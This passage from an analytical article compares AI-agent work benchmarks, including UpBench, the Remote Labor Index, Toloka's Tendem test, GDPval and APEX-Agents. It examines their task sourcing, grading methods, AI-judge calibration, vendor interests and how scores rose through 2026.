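After a failed attempt, the expert comments on each criterion and the agent revises its deliverable in response. The share of these second attempts that succeed, which Yi and colleagues call the rescue rate, was 23% for Claude, 18% for Gemini and 19% for GPT-5. The agents did not retry every failed job. The published rates imply that Claude retried 159 of 194, Gemini 222 of 258, and GPT-5 237 of 259. If they had retried them all, the completion rates after feedback would have been a little higher. For Claude, the same rescue rate on the remaining 35 jobs would have raised the total from 51% to about 54%.

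Upwork's "up to 70%" refers to GPT-5, which completed 63 jobs alone and 45 more with an expert's feedback, an increase of 71%. Those 45 jobs are 14% of all the jobs, and the relative gain is large because GPT-5 completed so few alone. Claude gained only 29%, but it completed more jobs without help (128) than GPT-5 did with feedback (108), so in this experiment choosing a better model helped more than adding a human reviewer.

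The completion rate after feedback also couldn't have gone down, because jobs that passed the first time kept their pass and only failures went back to the agent. If an expert's advice made a deliverable worse, the job remained a failure. Some gain was therefore close to guaranteed, though its size is informative.

A language model also gives different answers on different attempts, so some failures would turn into passes without any feedback. The obvious control is to let the agent retry the same failed jobs without feedback and compare the two rescue rates. Yi and colleagues didn't run this control, and they list its absence among the study's limitations. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, a 2026 outside review of the index, makes the same criticism and adds that only highly rated freelancers gave feedback, so the results may not hold for less experienced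 reviewers.

Grading errors probably inflate the gain too. If a grader wrongly fails a good deliverable, the mistake can be corrected on the second attempt, which then counts as a rescue. Jobs that a grader wrongly passed were not regraded. According to Upwork, the experts who scored the work also gave the feedback and guided the agents through further attempts. A person who has just told an agent how to fix a spreadsheet may be more inclined to accept the new version. Having a different grader mark both versions, without knowing which came first, would have prevented most of these problems.

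Expert feedback very likely helps. The comments name specific faults, and an agent told it left out a column can usually add it. Rubric scores on the retried jobs rose by roughly 40 to 70% in relative terms, which would be a large gain from chance alone. But the study can't separate the effect of the advice from that of another try.

Yi and colleagues gave Claude a third attempt and used the result to estimate that an agent could complete at most 57% of the jobs, however often it tried. They fitted an equation with three unknowns to three data points, so almost any results of this shape would have fit. They then assumed the same 57% limit for the other two models. They warn that small errors in the data could shift the estimate considerably, and it is best treated as a rough illustration.

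It is also unclear how much expert time the feedback takes. VentureBeat reports that experts spent an average of 20 minutes on each round of review, while People Managing People gives 14.5 minutes for a run with human guidance and 3.6 minutes for one without. If both reports are right, the 14.5 minutes can't include all of the expert's time. Rabinovich told VentureBeat that working with an agent takes "orders of magnitude" less time than working alone, but the study didn't time anyone working alone. Upwork reports that the original projects lasted from nine hours to more than 100 days, but 90% of the budgets were between $10 and $200, so much of that time was presumably spent waiting.

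### Jobs that the agents had no means of doing

The agents had tools for reading text attachments and saving their work, but no web access. Yi and colleagues kept the agents basic to compare the models themselves, and they warn that agents with more tools could do better.

The restriction made some jobs impossible. The bank directory requires the agent to copy data from a website it couldn't open. The contact list requires the names, email addresses and LinkedIn pages of marketing managers at hundreds of possible companies, which nobody could supply from memory. The agent failed this job both alone and with an expert's help, but a freelancer without an internet connection would have failed too, so the failures are no evidence about agents that can search the web. People Managing People notes both failures and treats them as a warning to companies that hand similar work to AI.

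Such jobs are probably common in the benchmark, because lead generation (finding potential customers and their contact details) is the main kind of work among its 59 sales and marketing jobs. Images are among the most common attachments, but the paper mentions tools only for text. If the agents couldn't view images, they designed the booking app without seeing the client's sketches.

Experts had judged these postings complete because a human freelancer could do the work from them. The pipeline needed a second check to determine whether an agent had the means to do it. Yi and colleagues call their results conservative estimates of what agents can achieve. That is fair with respect to tools, but access to the rubric would raise the scores, and the choice of jobs also raises them.

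### The choice of simple jobs

Rabinovich told VentureBeat that Upwork chose simple tasks to give agents "some kind of traction", because it expected them to make no progress on harder ones. Nearly all the jobs cost less than $500. Jobs of this type account for less than 6% of client spending on Upwork, and the company says the complex, open-ended work it left out is typical of the vast majority of work on the platform.

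This is a reasonable way to design a test. If every model scored near zero, the benchmark couldn't distinguish between them or show whether feedback helped. But Rabinovich also argues that if agents need oversight on simple jobs, human judgment must be indispensable as work gets more complex. The results support this weakly at best, because agents failed some of the simple jobs for lack of a browser, and a browser would help with complex jobs as well.

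### Upwork's interest in the result

Upwork makes its money when clients hire people, so it has a strong interest in the finding that AI works best alongside them. Rabinovich announced the results as validating the company's "core thesis" that the future of work is humans and AI together. Investors were worried about AI at the time. VentureBeat quotes Upwork's finance chief, Erica Gessert, as saying in October 2025 that AI had been "a huge overhang for our valuation". Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026) reports in *Upwork's CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* that in March 2026 the company's chief executive was still disputing "overblown headlines" about AI pushing human labor aside.

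Upwork also has reasons to want accurate numbers. It is building an AI system called Uma to divide clients' projects between people and machines, and clients will be unhappy if it sends their jobs to the wrong one. According to VentureBeat, Upwork wants to set quality standards before letting agents work on the platform. The research paper discloses its weaknesses, including the missing control, and Upwork displays a job that failed even with expert help. There is no sign that anyone tampered with the scores.

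The company's interest is easier to see in the claim on its page that "the best results do come from humans and agents working together". The experiment compared agents alone with agents that had human help, but it didn't test humans working alone. Upwork selected only jobs that freelancers had completed and been paid for, so freelancers had met the client's standard on all 322. The best human-assisted agent completed about half of them by the rubric's standard. The two standards aren't comparable, but nothing in the data suggests that the combination produces better work than a freelancer alone.

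An independent group could test this by grading the original deliverables and rerunning the agents. Upwork told VentureBeat that it planned to release the benchmark to researchers. In August 2026, the benchmark's page still described the initial 322 jobs and offered a waiting list for people who wanted to test an agent.

### What has changed since the tests

Upwork hasn't published UpBench scores for newer models, and People Managing People's review still relies on the 2025 results. All three models are more than a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

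Clients' behavior has since changed. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), reports that Upwork's management acknowledged in early 2026 that AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less, which is almost exactly UpBench's price range. It also reports that entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of the year. Rabinovich, in whose benchmark agents failed most simple writing jobs, now describes low-level work such as making logos and writing summaries as completely automated, according to People Managing People.

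Better models and tools probably explain part of this change. Clients who use AI themselves also don't need its work to satisfy a rubric. They can explain what they meant, ask for another version, and accept a contact list without a frozen header row.

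## The Remote Labor Index: finished projects bought from freelancers

UpBench's experts couldn't see the finished work or the messages behind it. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers, avoided this problem by buying finished projects from the freelancers who had done them. They used these projects in the Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025.

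Agents work from the freelancer's description of the job, which is probably closer to what the client finally ordered than the public posting is. In October 2025, the best agent matched the freelancers on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026, the best score was 41.3%. The models improved a great deal between those dates, but the testers also changed how they ran them.

### Buying old work

Mazeika and colleagues posted a job on Upwork for each category of work they wanted and hired freelancers to submit samples of past projects. They recruited 358 people, who had on average worked 2,341 hours over 89 jobs on Upwork and earned $23,364, or about $10 an hour. (Brand and Burnham give similar figures as minimums, but they are averages.) The freelancers supplied 550 projects at an average price of $41 each and confirmed that they had the right to sell them. After several rounds of review and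 a few additions from elsewhere, the benchmark had 240 projects.

The published breakdown lists 207 projects from the Upwork recruits, seven that came from unusual lines of work or were commissioned for the benchmark, and 33 that the builders found online and used with their creators' permission. These total 247, so the breakdown probably predates the last removals. About one project in six came from outside the main collection, and some of those may never have had a paying client.

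The professionals also reported how long the work had taken them. The median is 11.5 hours, and the mean is higher, at 28.9 hours, because a few projects took hundreds of hours. Many of the reported times are round numbers, and ranges were recorded as their midpoints.

Freelancers chose which projects to sell, which probably affected the sample. Someone offered $41 for an old project will tend to pick one that looks good and whose files are easy to find. Brand and Burnham also worry that such a small payment may not have encouraged people to supply realistic material. If freelancers mostly sold their better work, the agents are being compared with somewhat better work than the average client gets.

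### Work the builders left out

Before recruiting anyone, Mazeika and colleagues went through Upwork's 64 subcategories and removed those that didn't suit a standardized test.

| Reason for exclusion | Example |
|---|---|
| Needs physical work | Local photography |
| Needs contact with the client | Tutoring |
| Needs a team | Project management |
| Has no clear end | Long-term contractor roles |
| Uses the client's live systems | Testing a client's website |
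| Shows results only later | Search engine optimization |
| Produces something a web viewer can't show | Desktop applications |
| Involves too much personal data | Most legal work |
| AI can already do much of it | Content writing |

The Remote Labor Index also excluded projects that involved copying data from low-traffic websites or sites that forbid bots. The paper gives the number of remaining subcategories as 43 in one place and 45 in another, but removing the 18 it lists as excluded would leave 46.

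Most of these rules make grading possible. A grader can inspect a floor plan immediately, but would have to wait months to learn whether a web page had risen in the search results. Graders look at everything in a browser-based viewer that the builders wrote. It opens dozens of formats, including layered Photoshop files and engineering drawings, but it can't run desktop programs.

The rule about content writing is different because it depends on what AI could do in 2025. Mazeika and colleagues dropped the whole subcategory, along with business writing and sales copy, because they thought models could already complete many of these projects and including them would add little information. In other fields, they didn't treat a model's success on an individual project as a reason to remove it.

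This is sensible for a benchmark meant to track progress, but it also lowered the scores. An agent that could do all the copywriting on Upwork would have scored almost no higher on the Remote Labor Index because of it. UpBench instead selected simple jobs, so the same model can score low on the Remote Labor Index and higher on UpBench.

### From the freelancer's files to a standard brief

The freelancers supplied the briefs along with their files. Editors then checked that each brief and its input files contained everything needed to do the work, and asked the freelancer about anything missing or unclear. They rearranged every brief under three headings, "Work description", "Provided material" and "Deliverables", and kept the client's phrasing where possible. They also replaced company names and logos with invented ones, blurred clients' faces, and requested sharper copies of poor images.

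The brief may contain details that the client never put in the posting, because someone who has finished a job knows which questions came up, and a complete brief has to answer them. An agent can therefore start work without the discussion that a freelancer often needs. The testers also told the agents not to ask any questions.

Some freelancers' deliverables contained features that the editors had left out of the brief, so the builders told graders in a note to ignore those features. Fewer than 20 projects have notes of any kind.

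Mazeika and colleagues published ten projects as examples and kept 230 private so that developers couldn't train models on them. Some of the deliverables came from websites where they are still available, and agents can browse the web during the test, so the testers block those sites. Brand and Burnham point out that copies may exist on sites that aren't blocked.

### The earbuds project

In one of the public projects, a client wanted five short 3D-animated video clips to market a new design of wireless earbuds, plus 3D models of the earbuds and their case. The brief lists four features to show: soft silicone tips, a stem that comes off so the user can replace the battery, a sleek charging case, and markings for left and right. The input files are five still images. Three show the earbuds from the front, back and top, one shows how the battery comes out, and one shows the case.

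For this job, a freelancer has to work out a solid shape from three flat views, build it in 3D software, and make the silicone and plastic look convincing. The stem has to separate as the client's picture shows. The freelancer then has to light, animate and render each clip, and export the models in a format other programs can open. According to Brand and Burnham, the freelancer reported 60 hours of work, among the longest times in the public set.

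Even this edited brief is incomplete, because it calls for five clips but lists only four features. A freelancer could have asked what the fifth clip should show, but an agent had to decide without asking.

GPT-5 failed the project in the original tests. A rubric like UpBench's might have checked for five clips in the right format, a removable stem and visible markings. An agent could pass all of those checks with crude gray shapes that no company would use in an advertisement.

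### Grading from a client's point of view

Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics in their early tests and abandoned them because of this problem, which mattered most in work that is hard to specify, such as design. They asked graders for one overall judgment instead. A grader reads the brief, looks through the input files and the freelancer's deliverable, and then examines the agent's work. The grader gives it one of three marks and explains the decision in writing:

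- 1: it satisfies the brief less well than the freelancer's work, or is of much lower quality, so a reasonable client wouldn't accept it.
- 2: it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
- 3: it meets the standard for a 2 and is better overall than the freelancer's work.

The automation rate is the share of projects with a 2 or a 3.

Graders had to judge the work as a reasonable client would, not by their own taste. If the freelancer's work had small flaws or omissions, they were to forgive similar ones in the agent's. Their training covered typical AI mistakes, such as nonsense text in images or a house that changes shape from one view to the next. They could stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable.

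Brand and Burnham wanted to know more about how graders were led to judge work as a paying customer would, rather than by superficial features. The training rules partly explain this. However, graders were limited to about 20 minutes and took 11.4 on average, which isn't long to inspect work that may have taken a person 60 hours. It was probably enough in 2025, when the faults were usually obvious. Mazeika and colleagues expected grading to take longer as the agents improved.

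The three marks also leave a gap. If an agent's deliverable lacks one small thing that the freelancer included, but a client would still accept it, it falls just short of a 2 and doesn't fit the description of a 1 either. This hardly mattered when most deliverables were very poor, but it affects more projects as agents come closer to the freelancers' standard.

Three graders judged each deliverable independently, and the majority decided. They agreed 94.4% of the time, but because so few deliverables passed, this is weak evidence that graders can recognize good work. Two graders who each passed 3% of the deliverables at random would also agree about 94% of the time, since both would fail nearly everything.

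Mazeika and colleagues' other checks are more useful. They reviewed every deliverable that graders had passed, so the few successes are probably genuine. Two of them also regraded attempts at 50 randomly chosen projects and found none that graders had wrongly failed. This sample was only large enough to show, with 95% confidence, that such mistakes affected at most 5.8% of deliverables. That limit is more than twice the best score at the time, so the true score could have been considerably higher.

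### The first scores and the one-hour limit

Manus, a commercial agent, was the best of the six agents in October 2025, completing six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five each, GPT-5 four, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent three and Gemini 2.5 Pro two, so one lucky result could change the order.

(According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the page with the leaderboard, only the 230 private projects count toward the scores. But the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of projects only out of 240, so the ten public ones seem to count as well.)

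To get a more precise ranking, graders also compared the agents' deliverables with one another. Mazeika and colleagues turned these comparisons into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They set the freelancers' rating at 1,000, and a difference of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated side. Among the agents, Manus scored highest, at 509, and Gemini lowest, at 411. Newer models generally ranked above older ones, so there was some progress even among deliverables that no client would have accepted.

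In about 400 evaluations, graders found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, and corrupt, empty or unusable files in 17.6%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes. The successes were mostly small creative or text-based projects, such as separating vocals from a song, writing a report, or making two Halloween advertisements for Facebook.

An agent may produce a corrupt file because the model is poor or because its working environment is. Brand and Burnham suspect that the original tests understated what the models could do. Agents had one hour for each project, and their computers came with little of the software they needed. Some standard programs, such as Photoshop, don't run on the Linux system the testers used, so agents had to use weaker alternatives. Another setup strongly encouraged agents to use a few supplied tools, including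 Google's Veo 3 for video. If Veo garbled the lettering in an advertisement, the error counted against the model being tested.

Agents spent $2.34 per deliverable on average, and none reached the $30 limit. They either ran out of time or stopped because they considered the work finished.

The benchmark's developers told Brand and Burnham that they had since installed more software and allowed much more time. With these changes, Claude Opus 4.5 still completed only nine projects, or 3.75%. Opus 4.6 led the leaderboard in February 2026 with ten, or 4.17%. Better conditions alone didn't bring the agents close to professional standards. The early models might still have scored noticeably higher with more time, because one more success would have raised Manus's total by a sixth.

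### New models and a new setup in July 2026

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, reported much higher results. GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3%, and Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%. The testers had changed nearly everything about how the agents worked.

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
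| Time limit | One hour | 24 hours |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Software | Little installed in advance | Over 30 professional applications |
| Agent program | Commercial agents, OpenHands or Scale AI's own setup | Claude Code or Codex CLI |
| Checking | Mostly left to the agent | A separate critic agent |

Claude Code and Codex CLI are the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to developers. The testers added a tool for taking screenshots, clicking and typing, so the models could use programs such as Blender for 3D work and Audacity for sound. The models could also use a powerful graphics processor for tasks like rendering video. Fable 5 had a higher spending limit because it costs more to run, and the testers wanted most projects to finish before reaching the limit.

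The critic, a separate agent, may have been the most useful addition. Agents tend to overrate their own work, so the critic opened the files, compared them with the brief, and asked for changes as a demanding client would. The first agent revised its work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. In the 2025 tests, the testers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check its own output with screenshots, but it completed only five projects. According to the Center for AI Safety, the new arrangement improved results and let agents make better use of a larger budget.

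It's hard to tell how much of the increase came from the models and how much from the setup. An older model's score under the July conditions would be the clearest evidence, but the late July leaderboard didn't include one. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is more informative, because both used Claude Code with a critic and the same time limit. Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects, so much of its lead must be due to the model.

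### The 22 missing projects

Two newsletters, Import AI (2026) and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%, slightly above the current figure. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese article about the original results, US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. The other 22 were spread evenly over different fields and levels of difficulty. Even if Fable 5 had failed all of them, it would have scored 14.6%, still well ahead of Opus 4.8.

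These percentages imply 35 successes out of 218 projects. The revised score of 15.8% fits 38 out of 240, so the testers probably ran the remaining 22 projects later and Fable 5 succeeded on three of them. The missing projects made little difference to the score.

The Center for AI Safety also published three of Fable 5's failures. In one, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier models' rings, but on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude, a fault that a hurried grader could easily miss.

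### Long projects weren't harder for the agents

Researchers often describe AI progress with a time horizon, the length of task a model can reliably complete, measured by how long a person would need. The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. This holds fairly well for programming, but in the July results, agents did about as well on long projects as on short ones, or even slightly better.

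The agents still could not do some work that a skilled person finishes quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a fast-moving game. But they could finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours. The 60 hours the freelancer spent on the earbuds are therefore a poor guide to whether an agent could do the same job. The Center for AI Safety kept the automation rate as its main measure.

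### Scores since July

Anthropic introduced a new version of Fable on November 9 (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports its score of 41.3% from Anthropic's published comparisons, along with scores for two other recent models. The project counts below are calculated from the percentages.

| Agent | Score reported by | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
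|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be due to chance. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, its score would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 are only one project apart, so they are effectively tied.

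Anthropic lists vision among the improvements in Fable 5.2. Better vision would help on a benchmark of largely visual work, because an agent that can see a badly made ring has a chance to fix it. The new model is also faster and cheaper to run than Fable 5.1, so it can do and check more work within a given budget.

Hinchcliffe notes that the best score has doubled roughly every three months. At that pace, it would pass the maximum of 100% by the spring of 2027, so the growth has to slow down. Hinchcliffe also warns against reading 41.3% as the share of jobs that AI will eliminate. One reason is that the benchmark excludes projects that depend on talking to a client or working in a team.

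### AI graders were too generous

Human grading is slow and expensive, and it gets more so as the agents' work improves. The Center for AI Safety therefore built an AI judge, an agent that opens the freelancer's deliverable and the AI's in the appropriate software and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers calibrated the judge on results from Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and a later version of Manus. Human graders had accepted 3.3% of these agents' work overall, so they adjusted the judge's threshold until it accepted about the same share.

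They then tried the judge on two newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while human graders had accepted 6.25%. It accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human graders had accepted 8.33%. The judge overstated the two scores by factors of 2.9 and 2.3, or roughly 3 and 2.5 under other reasonable thresholds.

The researchers chose the threshold to produce the close match on the older models, so the match is limited evidence that the judge is accurate. It also doesn't show whether the judge accepted the right deliverables, because it compares only how many were accepted.

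GPT-5.5's work on an apartment project shows how a judge can miss faults. The client wanted a redesigned bathroom, with a 3D model and realistic pictures of the room. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A grader could discover this only by opening the model. Agents are still weak at operating 3D software, so an AI judge tends to miss the same faults as the agent that made them.

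The critic may have made the problem worse. In July, agents revised their work until the critic, another AI, approved it. That process removes only the faults an AI can detect, which would make the finished work look better to an AI judge than to a person. The researchers could test this by having the judge grade work the same model produced with and without a critic.

The judge did rank the models in nearly the same order as the human graders. The Center for AI Safety concludes that the judge is useful for tracking relative progress, but this is true only of the models' order. Human graders found that GPT-5.5's success rate was almost double the older models' 3.3%, while the judge's grades would have shown a fivefold increase.

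The same issue affects other benchmarks of professional work. OpenAI built an automated grader for GDPval, its own set of such tasks, and found that it agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. Another organization runs a version called GDPval-AA, in which an AI model compares the deliverables. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 still does better than Fable 5.2 on that version. On the Remote Labor Index, however, Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 5.5. Both results could be right because the benchmarks contain different kinds of work, but someone choosing a model to make product animations would do better to trust the human graders.

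## New tasks written to match marketplace categories

The builders of the Remote Labor Index had to buy old projects, disguise the companies in them and fill gaps in the briefs. It is easier to borrow only a marketplace's categories and pay people to write new tasks that fit them. *Tendem* (Chernyshev, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test a service of the same name from the company Toloka. In the service, an AI agent does most of a client's job, while a human expert steps in at difficult points and checks the result.

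They gave the same 94 tasks to Tendem, to freelancers on Upwork, and to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse the web and use other tools.

### The tasks

Chernyshev and colleagues picked common categories of work from Upwork, Freelancer.com and Fiverr, another large freelance marketplace. They then paid practitioners to write tasks with clear acceptance criteria and attached material, such as spreadsheets, PDFs or links. The writers used no personal data and avoided regulated fields such as medicine and law.

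| Area | Tasks | Kinds of work |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 28 | Automating workflows and collecting data (11 together), structuring raw data (6), scheduling (3), extracting content from documents (3), validating contact details (3), converting formats (2) |
| Marketing | 24 | Market research reports (10), writing content (7), collecting business contacts (4), proofreading (3) |
| Analysis | 22 | Dashboards and summaries (8), market research reports (8), exploring datasets (5), customer interviews or feedback (1) |
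| Sales | 20 | Collecting business contacts (14), completing missing fields (6) |

Nearly half the tasks involve contact lists and similar records (27 tasks) or market research reports (18). Chernyshev and colleagues say the tasks approximate the distribution of work on freelance marketplaces, but they publish no marketplace figures for comparison.

### Cheap freelancers, possibly with AI

The testers posted each task on Upwork and collected proposals. They accepted the lowest suitable bid without negotiating, preferring freelancers with a job success score above 80% or promising newcomers. The invented tasks therefore became paid jobs, with a test team as the client.

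The testers didn't tell the freelancers whether they could use AI, so some may have pasted the task into ChatGPT. The paper calls their work the "human-only" baseline, but it is better described as what a client could get in 2025 by hiring cheaply on Upwork. It doesn't show how well people do the tasks without AI.

One rater judged the three deliverables for each task, with the system names removed. The rater marked accuracy, completeness and style, then gave a separate overall mark. "Good" means a client could use the work as delivered, "Mediocre" means it needs some edits, and "Bad" means it needs substantial rework. The task counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

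| | Tendem | Upwork freelancers | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 70 (74.5%) | 50 (53.2%) | 38 (40.4%) |
| Mediocre | 15 | 24 | 18 |
| Bad | 8 | 20 | 34 |
| Declined the task | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Median time to delivery | 16.4 hours | 35 hours | About 8 minutes |
| Median price | $32 | $50 | Subscription |
| Average price | $69.20 | $48 | Subscription |

Tendem's lead over the freelancers is too large to be due to chance. The freelancers' lead over ChatGPT Agent is less certain, because a gap of 12 tasks or more in either direction would occur about one time in twelve if the two were equally good.

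The freelancers' score may be the most useful number in Toloka's test, because UpBench has no human scores. Paid freelancers delivered client-ready work on barely half the tasks, and about a fifth of their deliverables needed substantial rework. The tasks and grading differ from UpBench's, and more expensive freelancers might have done better. Even so, people may score far below 100% on a strict test.

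The prices are less favorable to Tendem than the paper suggests. Its median price was 36% lower than the freelancers', but its average was 44% higher because a few tasks needed a lot of expert time. All 94 tasks cost about $6,500 through Tendem and $4,500 through Upwork, which is $93 per "Good" result for Tendem and $90 for Upwork. Tendem's figure covers only labor and AI use, so Toloka might charge a customer more.

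### Toloka tested its own product

The paper appeared in the month Toloka opened Tendem to early users, a launch it announced in *Tendem introduces a new standard for getting work done better and faster* (2025). On its product page, *Introducing Tendem*, Toloka advertises the results as "outperforming humans and pure AI". Toloka chose the categories, commissioned the tasks, picked the freelancers and recruited the raters from its own professional network.

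Some of these choices probably helped Tendem. The test leaves out medical and legal advice, which Tendem doesn't offer. Tendem also asks clients clarifying questions and checks the quality of its work before delivery. Chernyshev and colleagues don't say whether the testers answered freelancers' questions or sent weak work back for changes, as a client on Upwork can. If the testers graded the first submission, one more message to the freelancer might have been enough to fix some of the 24 "Mediocre" deliverables.

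Using a single rater per task is also a weakness. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found that experts comparing professional work agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Random disagreement would tend to obscure differences between systems, though, so it wouldn't explain Tendem's lead. A rater who recognized a system by its style would be a bigger problem. Patwardhan and colleagues also removed names, but noticed that OpenAI's models often used em dashes and that Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Chernyshev and colleagues acknowledge that style may have affected their results too.

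To their credit, they published every task and deliverable, including the freelancers' work, so an independent group could regrade all of it.

### No client wanted the work

Writing new tasks has practical advantages. Nobody has to remove a client's name from the files, the instructions can be complete from the start, and people and AI systems can do the same tasks. Because the testers hired the freelancers themselves, they also recorded prices and delivery times instead of asking people to remember them.

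But no client needed the results, so the practitioners had to imagine what a client would care about, and the raters had to imagine whether that client would be satisfied. For example, a rater can mark a contact list "Good" without emailing anyone on it, whereas a sales team would soon find out how many addresses bounced.

The tasks also lack the client's wording. A practitioner writing clear acceptance criteria would normally remove a contradiction like the one in UpBench's bank directory. Toloka nevertheless says its tasks include "ambiguous briefs", and the paper recommends Tendem for ambiguous work. The paper doesn't report results separately for vague and clear tasks, so the test offers little support for that recommendation.

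### Professional tasks without a marketplace

Experts can also write tasks without referring to freelance work. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. They then chose 44 well-paid occupations in those sectors whose work is mostly digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total, and supplied their own deliverables. In one task, a supervisor at a private investigation firm turns two field reports into a report on an insurance claim. GDPval covers salaried work that clients rarely post on freelance sites.

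Brand and Burnham classify GDPval's tasks as devised by experts, unlike the real projects in the Remote Labor Index. Patwardhan and colleagues say that each GDPval task is based on a professional's actual work, which makes the distinction less sharp. Devised tasks may closely follow real assignments, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), from the recruiting and data company Mercor, also recreates part of an office environment. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days on invented projects. They took roles such as partner or analyst, exchanged emails and produced deliverables, while one of them played the customer. The 33 projects contain an average of 166 files each, and professionals then wrote 480 tasks that require an agent to find the right files.

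One task asks for a company's price-to-earnings ratio, using a share price from a valuation model and earnings from the company's financial statements. A manager might easily ask an analyst for this, but hardly anyone would post it as a freelance job.

The writers also tried their tasks on leading models and revised the tasks to make them harder. Brand and Burnham can't tell how much this made the tasks differ from ordinary work. But because the writers were looking for failures, the first scores are a poor estimate of how often models fail in an office.

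Invented tasks have no record of being completed, so someone has to check that they can be done. Vidgen and colleagues had other experts complete 96 of them. About one in ten had a minor fault in its instructions, rubric or labels. The tasks took an average of 1.37 hours, less than the estimated 1.70.

In *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for digital work, Xu, Du and colleagues describe a trade-off between control and realism. Expert-designed tasks state their requirements most precisely, while tasks built around professional workspaces come closest to real delegation. The survey puts GDPval in the workspace group. Brand and Burnham consider GDPval less realistic, because it supplies only the information needed and has no messy environment to search. Their view is better supported, since at least half of GDPval's public tasks come with no more than one reference file.

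### High scores on devised tasks

At the time of Brand and Burnham's February 2026 review, the best model matched or beat the human deliverable on 74% of GDPval tasks, and the best APEX-Agents score was 30%. Both scores have since risen. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for that model on GDPval, and the current leaderboards in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* show Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2% on APEX-Agents.

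The two APEX-Agents figures aren't directly comparable because Mercor revised the benchmark in September. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that clearer tasks raised scores overall. The revised benchmark also no longer rewards models for listing several possible answers that happen to include the right one.

New tasks can show whether high scores carry over to similar work. Mercor wrote 132 new tasks in the style of GDPval. By its own scoring, Claude Opus 5.5 got 88.3% on the public GDPval tasks but 75.8% on the new ones. Models may have learned from the public tasks, or the new ones may be harder. Mercor sells expert-written tasks as training data, so it has an interest in showing that the public ones aren't enough.

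Scores on newly written tasks can also differ widely from scores on freelance projects. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.1% on APEX-Agents, about twice its 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The source of the tasks is only one possible reason for the gap, because most APEX-Agents tasks require short written answers, while most Remote Labor Index tasks require visual work.

### Complete instructions and whole jobs

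Brand and Burnham's doubts about automating whole jobs apply to both real tasks and newly written ones. In all three benchmarks they reviewed, the AI works alone from one fixed set of instructions and submits one result, without discussing what is wanted. The tasks also leave out the company policies and strategy that workers have to consider.

Brand and Burnham expect that if AI models score highly, they will change work much as coding agents changed programming. People would do less by hand and spend more time planning, delegating and checking.

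An experiment by Patwardhan and colleagues supports part of this argument. They cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Graders had rated 89% of the original tasks as well specified, which Patwardhan and colleagues take to mean that the tasks were about as clear as real assignments. But they also say that working out the context often takes effort in real life, so the graders' ratings are weak evidence that workers usually get clear instructions.

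Task writers can put some of this difficulty back. Bennett and colleagues placed clarifying details in emails, spreadsheets and other project files, and told the agents they might be there. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93% of its attempts, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%, although both did much better when they looked. This difference would not have shown up on fully specified tasks. But the answer is always in the files, so the agent never has to get it from a person.

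Brand and Burnham consider clean, self-contained tasks more natural for freelance work than for office work. An office worker deals with many systems, files and assignments at once, whereas a freelancer may receive only a brief and a few files from a stranger. This justifies including less background material in a freelance test, but not forbidding questions, since freelancers can ask them before and after taking a job. A high score would also be stronger evidence that a model can do a freelancer's job than a banker's, because one self-contained project can be a freelancer's entire contract, while a banker has to do many such tasks and decide which ones to do.

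## What clients' descriptions leave out, and what changes when AI drafts them
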